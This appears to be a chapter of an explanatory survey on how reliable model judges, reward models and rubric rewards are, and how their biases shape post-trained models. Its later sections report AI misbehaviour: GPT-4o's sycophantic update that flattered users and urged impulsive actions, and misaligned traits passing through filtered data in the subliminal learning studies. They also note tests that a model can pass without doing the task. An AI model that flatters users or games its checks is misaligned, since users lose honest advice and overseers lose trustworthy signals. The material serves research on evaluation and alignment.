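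| Judge | With the true answer | With passages from the literature | With only the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

The passages hardly helped Claude, because eight excerpts aren't enough to confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices. With only the question, Claude's verdicts were right 84.9% of the time, but a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time.

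A grader's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can also cancel out. With the passages, Claude's verdicts implied that 20.8% of the answers were right, almost exactly the true figure, although it had rejected 33.2% of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-14B's mistakes did not cancel out. Without the true answers, it gave the highest marks to the system that had looked nothing up, which was right only 4.2% of the time.

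Nobody could check these answers just by reading them, so the test is extreme. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used maths, reasoning and finance questions that a judge could in principle work out for itself. People marked 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers then separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The figures below measure agreement between the judge and the people.

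| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Reference by the judge | Reference by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

A judge that couldn't solve a problem was poor at grading other solutions to it, and a reference answer it had written itself helped little. A human-written reference largely fixed this. The human graders saw the same references, which probably explains some of the agreement in the last column.

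The reference also has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular test of chat assistants, and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gave an area of zero for a triangle whose area is 3. Judges also don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that when correct references were replaced with wrong ones, scores became unreliable if the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned in training. So if a judge has learned a popular misconception from its training data, a correct reference may not be enough to make it grade correctly.

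### When the reference is one good answer among many

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared how a judge performs when many responses could be good and when only one is correct, changing only the material that the judge saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 632 sentences from news summaries for factual errors, and it marked right and wrong answers to questions with a single correct answer.

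The judge was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone. Guessing gives 0.5. When the judge saw only the summary, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was (0.93 + 0.20)/2 = 0.565.

| Extra material shown to the judge | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
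|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| The source (the article or background facts) | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| A correct reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The reference was the most useful thing to show the judge for the quiz questions, but showing it alone did not help with the summaries. Adding it to the article made the judging of summaries worse, raising the share of sound sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated the reference as a complete list of acceptable content, and so reported an error when a summary accurately mentioned a detail that the reference left out.

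Repeat runs gave nearly the same results for the summaries, but they all used the same judge and the same collection of articles. The quiz result looks a little better than it should because right answers repeat the reference almost word for word, which makes them easy to recognise. Detecting wrong answers is harder, and the score on that task was 88.2% with the reference, only slightly higher than the 85.0% with the background facts.

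A sample joke is an even less reliable guide for judging other answers than a sample summary, since two summaries of an article at least draw on the same facts. A judge that compared every goldfish joke with a single approved one could easily make the same mistake, though Kumar and colleagues didn't test jokes.

### Grading from the answer alone

Most toasts and poems have neither a source nor a reference answer. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges without a reference tended to accept wrong answers. Across three languages, adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though fewer in most. People who marked a sample of the answers generally agreed with the changes.

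Other studies also describe lenient judges. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether a model had completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, or about two to one among the strongest judges, and the most common mistake was accepting unfinished work. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that scores from 12 judges varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good when seen alone.

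Judges without a reference can also be too strict. On the solar-cell questions, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of the right answers and accepted only 11.1% of the wrong ones. The judge of news summaries flagged most of the sound sentences, but it had been told to find errors, and the researchers counted a complaint if it came up in any of three runs. When the evidence isn't in the prompt, whether a judge is too strict or too lenient seems to depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

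A more capable judge can't always make up for missing evidence. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its sources didn't give enough information. Nothing in the reply looks wrong, and the judge found the error only after the researchers gave it the sources, one of which listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. Across 1,100 claims of this kind, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

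Judges also choose the better of two answers, often without a reference. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench that human experts had already made. The judges matched the experts' preference 79% to 85% of the time, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70 if each answer wins half the time. The percentages leave out comparisons that the experts called ties, while κ probably includes them. The judges may therefore be fairly good at picking a clear winner but much worse at recognising ties.

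### Position, length and tone

Judges' verdicts can also depend on features that shouldn't matter, the best known being the order of the answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how often verdicts changed when the two answers were swapped. Because verdicts can change even when the same prompt is repeated, they subtracted the rate at which that happened. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

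Norman and colleagues tested mostly older models and found more variation. They measured how far the share of comparisons won by the first answer, counted over both orders, was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which therefore favoured one position about 69% of the time. This measure can miss some changes because a judge that switches towards the first answer as often as towards the second scores zero.

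Position bias also affects decision models, a newer and much cheaper kind of judge. A decision model is usually a language model retrained to output a probability for each allowed verdict, with no written explanation. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested were sensitive to order, and the worst changed 24 verdicts in 100 beyond chance when the order was reversed. Telling the models to ignore the order didn't prevent this. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the bias but doubles the cost.

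Early model judges were known for preferring long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). Lukassen and colleagues found that judges now penalize padding. When they padded the better of two answers, all five of the 2026 judges turned against it in a noticeable share of cases. The two findings are compatible because long answers often contain more than padding.

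Tone still strongly affects automatic graders. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language-model judges were biased too. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify some of the changed verdicts. The test used answers to maths and science questions, where emotion is out of place. How judges react to emotion in writing that calls for it, such as a wedding toast, would need a separate test.

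Judges may also prefer their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, summarises earlier findings that judges recognise and favour text they have produced, possibly because it is familiar to them. If familiarity is the cause, a judge would also favour text from other models that write similarly. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test this bias because decision models don't write answers.

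### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to score an answer. It can be a checklist of yes-or-no items, such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a particular step, or a set of scales, such as grammar from 1 to 5. Developers also use rubrics to produce training rewards.

A rubric lists what a judge should check but doesn't supply the evidence needed to check it. Kumar and colleagues ran an experiment on assistants that answer questions from retrieved passages. They found that stating the requirements sharply reduced the judge's false complaints, but its whole gain in finding real errors came from seeing the passages.

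*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared automatic judges with people on nine datasets, including chemistry answers, medical advice, learners' essays and chatbot dialogue. On the two datasets with yes-or-no criteria, three inexpensive language-model judges matched the human verdict 70% to 80% of the time.

Language-model judges did worse on some of the scales. On learners' essays, people gave 36.3% of the items one of the top two levels, while no judge did so for more than 4.2%. The judges matched the human score exactly only 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for one human rater against the average of the others. On a set of assistant replies, a program that gave every reply the same scores was right 60% of the time and beat all three judges.

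Rao and Callison-Burch suspect the people were following conventions that the judges' rubrics didn't mention. For example, an essay rater may learn in training that a 4 allows a few mistakes, while a judge given only the description of that level applies it literally. Giving the judges sample essays for each level would directly test this explanation. The people and the judges had also read different instructions, because the researchers had written their own versions of the rubrics.

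### Testing a judge when several verdicts are defensible

These studies scored judges against computed answers or human labels. For a poem, the only available labels are opinions, so developers need other ways to check whether a judge is good.

The easiest test is to run the judge twice on the same input. This can expose a bad judge, but passing doesn't show that a judge is good, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study, the two with the strongest position biases, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, both scored above 0.95 for consistency. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

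A stronger test includes answers whose relative quality is known in advance. *GPBam* adds three controls to every law exam: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that repeats the facts without analysing them. The second control is good legal writing about the wrong case. A judge that scores either of the last two highly has failed, regardless of how people would grade the real essays. Passing is weaker evidence that a judge is reliable, because these cases are easy.

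The judge must still be compared with people, and the result depends on how those people record their opinions. Norman and colleagues cite research by Guerdan and colleagues (2025) on rating indeterminacy, which occurs when more than one rating of an answer is defensible. Suppose raters must label each of 100 jokes "dull", "amusing" or "hilarious". For 50 jokes, only one label is reasonable. The other 50 could fairly be called amusing or hilarious, and a small majority of raters chooses "amusing".

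Forcing each rater to choose one label can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose two judges label 100 items, 50 of which are clear cases. Judge A labels all the clear cases correctly and calls the rest "hilarious". Judge B gets 20 of the clear cases wrong and calls the rest "amusing". If most raters chose "amusing" for the unclear items, A matches the majority label 50% of the time and B 80%. If the raters could instead mark every label they considered reasonable, and they accepted both labels for the unclear items, A would score 100% and B would still score 80%.

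### Two studies of jokes

Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, studied Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny reply to a prompt. For each of 200 prompts, they collected several kinds of reply, including the highest- and lowest-voted replies from a humour website and jokes by three models. As a control, they included a popular reply to a different prompt. Four people and the same three models rated each reply from 0 to 4. The table gives the average funniness ratings.

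| Reply | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-voted human reply | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Lowest-voted human reply | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Popular reply to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4.1's joke | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's joke | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's joke | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
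| Deliberately serious reply | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

People found the misplaced replies the least funny, but the models rated them nearly as highly as real replies, although the rubric had a separate scale for relevance. GPT-4.1 gave them 2.6 out of 4 for relevance, compared with 0.9 from people. The models correctly identified replies that weren't meant to be funny, so they seem to have detected the form of a joke but not whether it fitted the prompt.

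Across individual replies, the correlation between the models' funniness ratings and people's was only 0.17 to 0.27. Disagreement among the people lowers any such correlation, but it can't explain gaps of 1.5 to 2.6 points in the average ratings of misplaced replies.

GPT-4.1 and Claude rated the models' jokes above the best human ones, and Gemini rated the two about equally. A shared preference for the way models write fits these scores better than self-preference, the explanation Sakabe and colleagues give, because GPT-4.1 and Claude both rated Gemini's jokes above their own.

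*HumorRank* reports a more favourable result. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B judged the same contests between jokes written by nine models, and their rankings of the models had a Kendall's τ of 0.889. τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine models form 36 pairs, so the two judges agreed on the order of 34 pairs and disagreed on two.

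As in the Cards Against Humanity study, however, models can agree with each other much more than with people. These two judges used the same prompt, which directed them to features such as incongruity and conciseness, so they may have ranked the models by those features. The researchers had also tried other judges and prompts, and excluded those that favoured their own model family or gave unstable rankings. All three Oogiri judges overrated misplaced replies, so their shared mistake would have counted as agreement if they had been compared only with each other.

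*HumorRank* compared its model judge with people. On pairs where both jokes were funny, the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But people agree only slightly better than chance on such pairs, so a judge can match that rate and still be of little use for choosing a single joke. The study compared jokes written for the same prompt, so it didn't test the failure that Sakabe and colleagues found.

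### Why a panel can be wrong together

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single judge. The majority can even be less accurate than a single judge. On 100 answers, each judge makes 20 errors, for a total of 60. If those errors fall on just 30 answers, with two judges wrong on each, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

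Rao and Callison-Burch measured how much real errors overlap. They took the 12 wrong answers that Jev, a decision model, was most confident about in each of the seven sets with rating scales, and checked whether three language-model judges had given the same wrong answers. Independent errors would still coincide sometimes, especially if every judge tends to mark low, so they estimated the expected overlap from how often each judge gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human score.

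| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

These figures cover only the most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the overlap exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 percentage points in six of the sets and by 9 in the seventh. In the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items on which the human raters had disagreed. Some of these may not be real errors, since the judges could have agreed on a defensible score that differed from the official one.

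When Rao and Callison-Burch combined the judges by taking the median score, the panel was never significantly more accurate than its best member. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did. Both results can be true, because a panel of small judges may beat one large judge and still be no better than its own best member. However, a developer without human labels wouldn't know which member was best.

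Because automatic judges can make the same mistakes, developers need to use some of their limited human labels on answers the judges agree on. If people label only the answers on which the judges disagree, they will miss any that every judge wrongly rates highly, such as an answer with a misplaced joke.

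## What happens when judgements become the training signal

A judge that overrates misplaced jokes will rank some models in the wrong order on a leaderboard. The harm is greater if developers train a model on that judge's scores, because training changes the model in whatever way raises the score, and the model will learn to write misplaced jokes. Post-training for open-ended tasks relies on judgements from people or other models, so a bias that hardly matters in one comparison can become a regular behaviour of the trained model.

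### From choices to scores

A reward model, which learns from choices between pairs of answers, is typically a language model adapted to output one number, r, for each answer. The training assumes the same Bradley–Terry model that researchers use to rank jokes, with each strength written as e to the power of r. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of 0 between the scores of answers A and B means that raters split evenly. If 60% of them prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and if 90% do, it is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

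The loss for each comparison is −ln P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one). Suppose ten people compare two jokes and six choose A. The average loss is 0.693 if the jokes have equal scores, 0.673 if A scores 0.41 higher, and 0.984 if A scores 2.20 higher. The loss is lowest at 0.41 because the reward model then predicts that 60% of people choose A, just as a language model's loss was lowest when its probability for Sydney matched the share of its documents that named Sydney. The reward model therefore learns to predict what raters choose, whatever their reasons.

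The score also doesn't show whether the 60% reflects different tastes or noisy choices, since both give a gap of 0.41. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, which is that the single number combines many qualities, so nobody can see which of them raised the score.

A reward model scores answers that nobody has compared by relying on features that winning answers tended to share, including irrelevant ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models give higher scores to the writing style of particular families of language models. Those families also generated much of the text in the open preference datasets, so other reward models trained on the same data probably have the same bias. A developer whose model writes in one of these styles may see high scores for mediocre answers. The bias is hard to subtract from the scores because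 style is hard to separate from content and its effect varies from prompt to prompt.

### Raising the score without straying too far

In the standard method, developers then train the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y an answer the model writes, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for straying from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. The number β sets how strict the penalty is. Developers need it because the reward model learned from fairly ordinary answers. Its scores for very unusual text are little more than guesses, and without a penalty the training could drift towards nonsense that happens to score well.

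This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

The trained model's odds of giving one answer rather than another are therefore the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(d/β). The table applies this to two jokes that the starting model tells equally often, where raters prefer one over the other by 60 to 40.

| β | Odds of the preferred joke | How often the trained model tells it |
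|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

With β = 1, the model tells the jokes in the proportions in which people prefer them. With β = 0.1, it almost never tells the second joke, although four people in ten prefer it. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but the calculation shows how a model can come to tell almost exclusively the joke that a modest majority prefers, even if the raters were careful and the reward model learned their preferences perfectly.

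### Familiar text and lost variety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters' choices themselves contain a bias that reduces variety. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and what is easy to process. If raters therefore slightly favour familiar wording, the reward has two parts:

r(x, y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y|x).

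The starting model's probability for an answer serves as the measure of familiarity, because that model learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x)^γ × e^(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the starting distribution. Suppose the starting model produces one joke with probability 0.6 and an equally good one with probability 0.4. If α is twice β, γ is 3. Then 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.77 and 0.23. With γ = 10, the first joke would have a probability of 0.98. The effect is like lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers and remains in the model's weights. It is strongest where many answers are about equally good, because they then differ mainly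 in familiarity.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more familiar answer got the higher helpfulness rating. It did so more often than chance, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure familiarity. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in familiarity went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

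This is good evidence that familiar answers win more often, but weaker evidence of a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so part of α could reflect real differences in quality. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. In one of those datasets, GPT-4 rather than people had chosen the preferred answers.

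There is other evidence that much of the variety is lost during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After preference training, repeated answers to 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA all had the same meaning. Most of those questions have a right answer, though, so some of this convergence may be desirable.

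A model can also lose variety when no raters are involved. For *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained 10,000 small models on samples from each artificial language they had designed, so they knew exactly how varied the output should be. Most models produced less varied output than the language, although some trained on very small samples produced more varied output. Typicality bias is therefore probably one cause among several.

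The proposed remedy is verbalized sampling, which needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that a sharpened model gives the most typical response to any request, which is one particular joke when the request is for a single joke but several jokes when the request is for a distribution. The table compares this method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five answers without probabilities. The automatic score measures how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, and 30 people also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

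| | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, people's rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people's rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people's rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieves about nine tenths of the improvement on both measures, but the probabilities matter more for poems and stories. In a separate test on simple questions with many possible answers, reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, its coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. For users who want variety, these results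 support asking for several answers at once, but asking for probabilities too may or may not help.

The diversity scores don't measure whether the jokes were funny. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade quality, and model judges are unreliable on humour. Smaller models also wrote somewhat worse answers when they had to produce several of them with probabilities.

### Flattery

People like answers that agree with them as well as answers that feel familiar. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one, and that reward models trained on people's choices sometimes scored such answers higher too. This may partly explain why most of the post-trained models that Gupta and colleagues tested often followed a user's wrong suggestion, while the base versions seldom did.

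The best-known failure of this kind followed an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

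Adding a useful signal to the main reward can lead training to favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the main reward, but the flattering one has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.60. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because it shows that the user was pleased, not whether the advice was good.

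### How the goblins spread

Users had rewarded flattery, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that nobody had intended to reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI searched for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the search. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors, but both words were still rare enough to seem harmless.

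Mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could pick a personality, and the instructions for the one called "Nerdy" were to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore almost 80 times as common per response with that personality as without it, whereas an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

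The instruction to be playful explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Using Codex, its coding assistant, the company compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher average scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

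The habit then spread to conversations where no one had chosen Nerdy, although the reward had applied only with that personality. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if the rate had tripled from 3 to 9 in 100 answers with the prompt, it might have tripled from 3 to 9 in 10,000 without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

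Model-written text then carried the habit into later training. OpenAI reuses some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for the model to imitate in the next round of training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

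OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so the company added an instruction for Codex that discouraged such language. The sequence of events and the audit fit OpenAI's explanation well. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward, but the company has published no such comparison.

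Unlike the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which came from faulty pages in the corpus, "goblin" is a real word that was already in the model's vocabulary. The model overused it because training rewarded it too often, so cleaning the pretraining text would not have helped. The problem was unusually easy to solve because "goblin" is a rare word whose uses anyone can count. The same process could spread misplaced confidence or a preference for certain arguments, which a word search would not find.

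### Traits that a filter can't see

A model can pass on a habit through text that shows no sign of it, so deleting every example with a goblin in it may not remove the habit. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal had no such effect.

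Harmful traits also passed through numbers. As the teacher, Cloud and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 that sometimes gave malicious answers to innocent questions after being trained on insecure computer code. They also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of normal teachers. When the training data consisted of correct worked solutions to school maths problems, the figure was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

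The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because they share a starting point. The effect did not appear when a model was shown the numbers in its prompt without being trained on them. The numbers therefore don't contain a coded message about owls that any reader could learn to decipher.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why the starting point matters, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher differs from the starting model by a small change in its weights, Δ. Its outputs on any input then shift by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student starts from the same weights, so it has the same J. One small training step to reduce the squared difference between their outputs moves the student's weights in the direction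 JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's is

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject thus moves the student towards it, or at worst sideways, and if Δ was the change that made the teacher like owls, the student moves towards owls too. A student from another base model has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers a small step, whereas real training takes many, so it shows that hidden transfer is possible and leaves its size to experiment.

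Experiments on subliminal learning have produced conflicting results. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared in open models when they trained all the weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, and only when that set was neither too small nor too large. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the opening instruction used in training, and in 12.9% without it.

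Nief and colleagues' result weakens the case for a general danger but doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains the models on which Cloud and colleagues found the most reliable effects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that another team also found transfer only with LoRA-style training, but treats this as a clue to the mechanism, not a reason to dismiss the effect. It also summarises a different group's study of seven traits, which usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing got worse. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that ordinary prose can carry traits too. It tested accurate paraphrases written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. Two of five preferences passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not at all.

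A judge's trait can pass to a student even through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge model with a favourite animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The student never saw anything the judge wrote, but in 17 of 48 combinations of models, animals and kinds of list, its preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animals' names by only about 7%, which was usually too little to alter the student's answers. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites, the transfer stopped.

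They found no transfer from judges of a different model family. A developer who trains on examples or scores from another company's model therefore has less reason to worry about hidden traits, but any model can still pick up visible traits, such as mentioning goblins, by imitating another model.

### Rewards from checks

Verifiable rewards avoid many of these problems because they don't depend on anybody's preference. A program runs the model's code or compares its final number with the correct answer, then gives a reward of 1 or 0, so flattering the user doesn't raise the reward. The reward can still be wrong, as when a Fibonacci function stores three values and passes a test that checks only those three, but developers can fix a faulty test more easily than they can change people's preferences.

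Many developers use these rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

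Most requests come with no check on the answer, which limits training that relies on one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language model use involves open-ended writing, such as stories, advice and explanations. Developers have therefore looked for a reward that works like a check for these tasks.

### Rubrics as rewards

In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues proposed *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which a model judge scores each attempt against a rubric and the score becomes the reward. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey, present such methods as a response to two earlier limits: preference scores don't explain what was good about an answer, and verifiable rewards don't cover open-ended tasks. With yes-or-no criteria, the reward used by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*,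 is

r = Σ wᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight.

A rubric for a wedding toast might give 5 points for getting the couple's names right, 3 for a story about them and 2 for taking less than three minutes to read. A short toast with the right names but no story scores 7/10 = 0.7. A toast that is too long but has the right names and a story scores 0.8. A program can check the length, and the judge decides the rest. Unlike a reward model, the rubric shows the reasons for a score. But a dull story earns the same 3 points as a moving one, and the choice of weights is still a matter of opinion.

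Li and colleagues had several language models write rubrics for about 110,000 requests. The models drafted criteria while looking at a sample answer, merged their drafts, and then compared two excellent answers to find harder criteria that would separate the best answers from good ones. The table shows the results of training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, first on example answers selected with these rubrics and then on rubric rewards. HealthBench tests medical conversations.

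| Model | HealthBench | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base model | 22.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, its developer's own post-training | 46.7 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, rubric training | 69.3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 84.0 |

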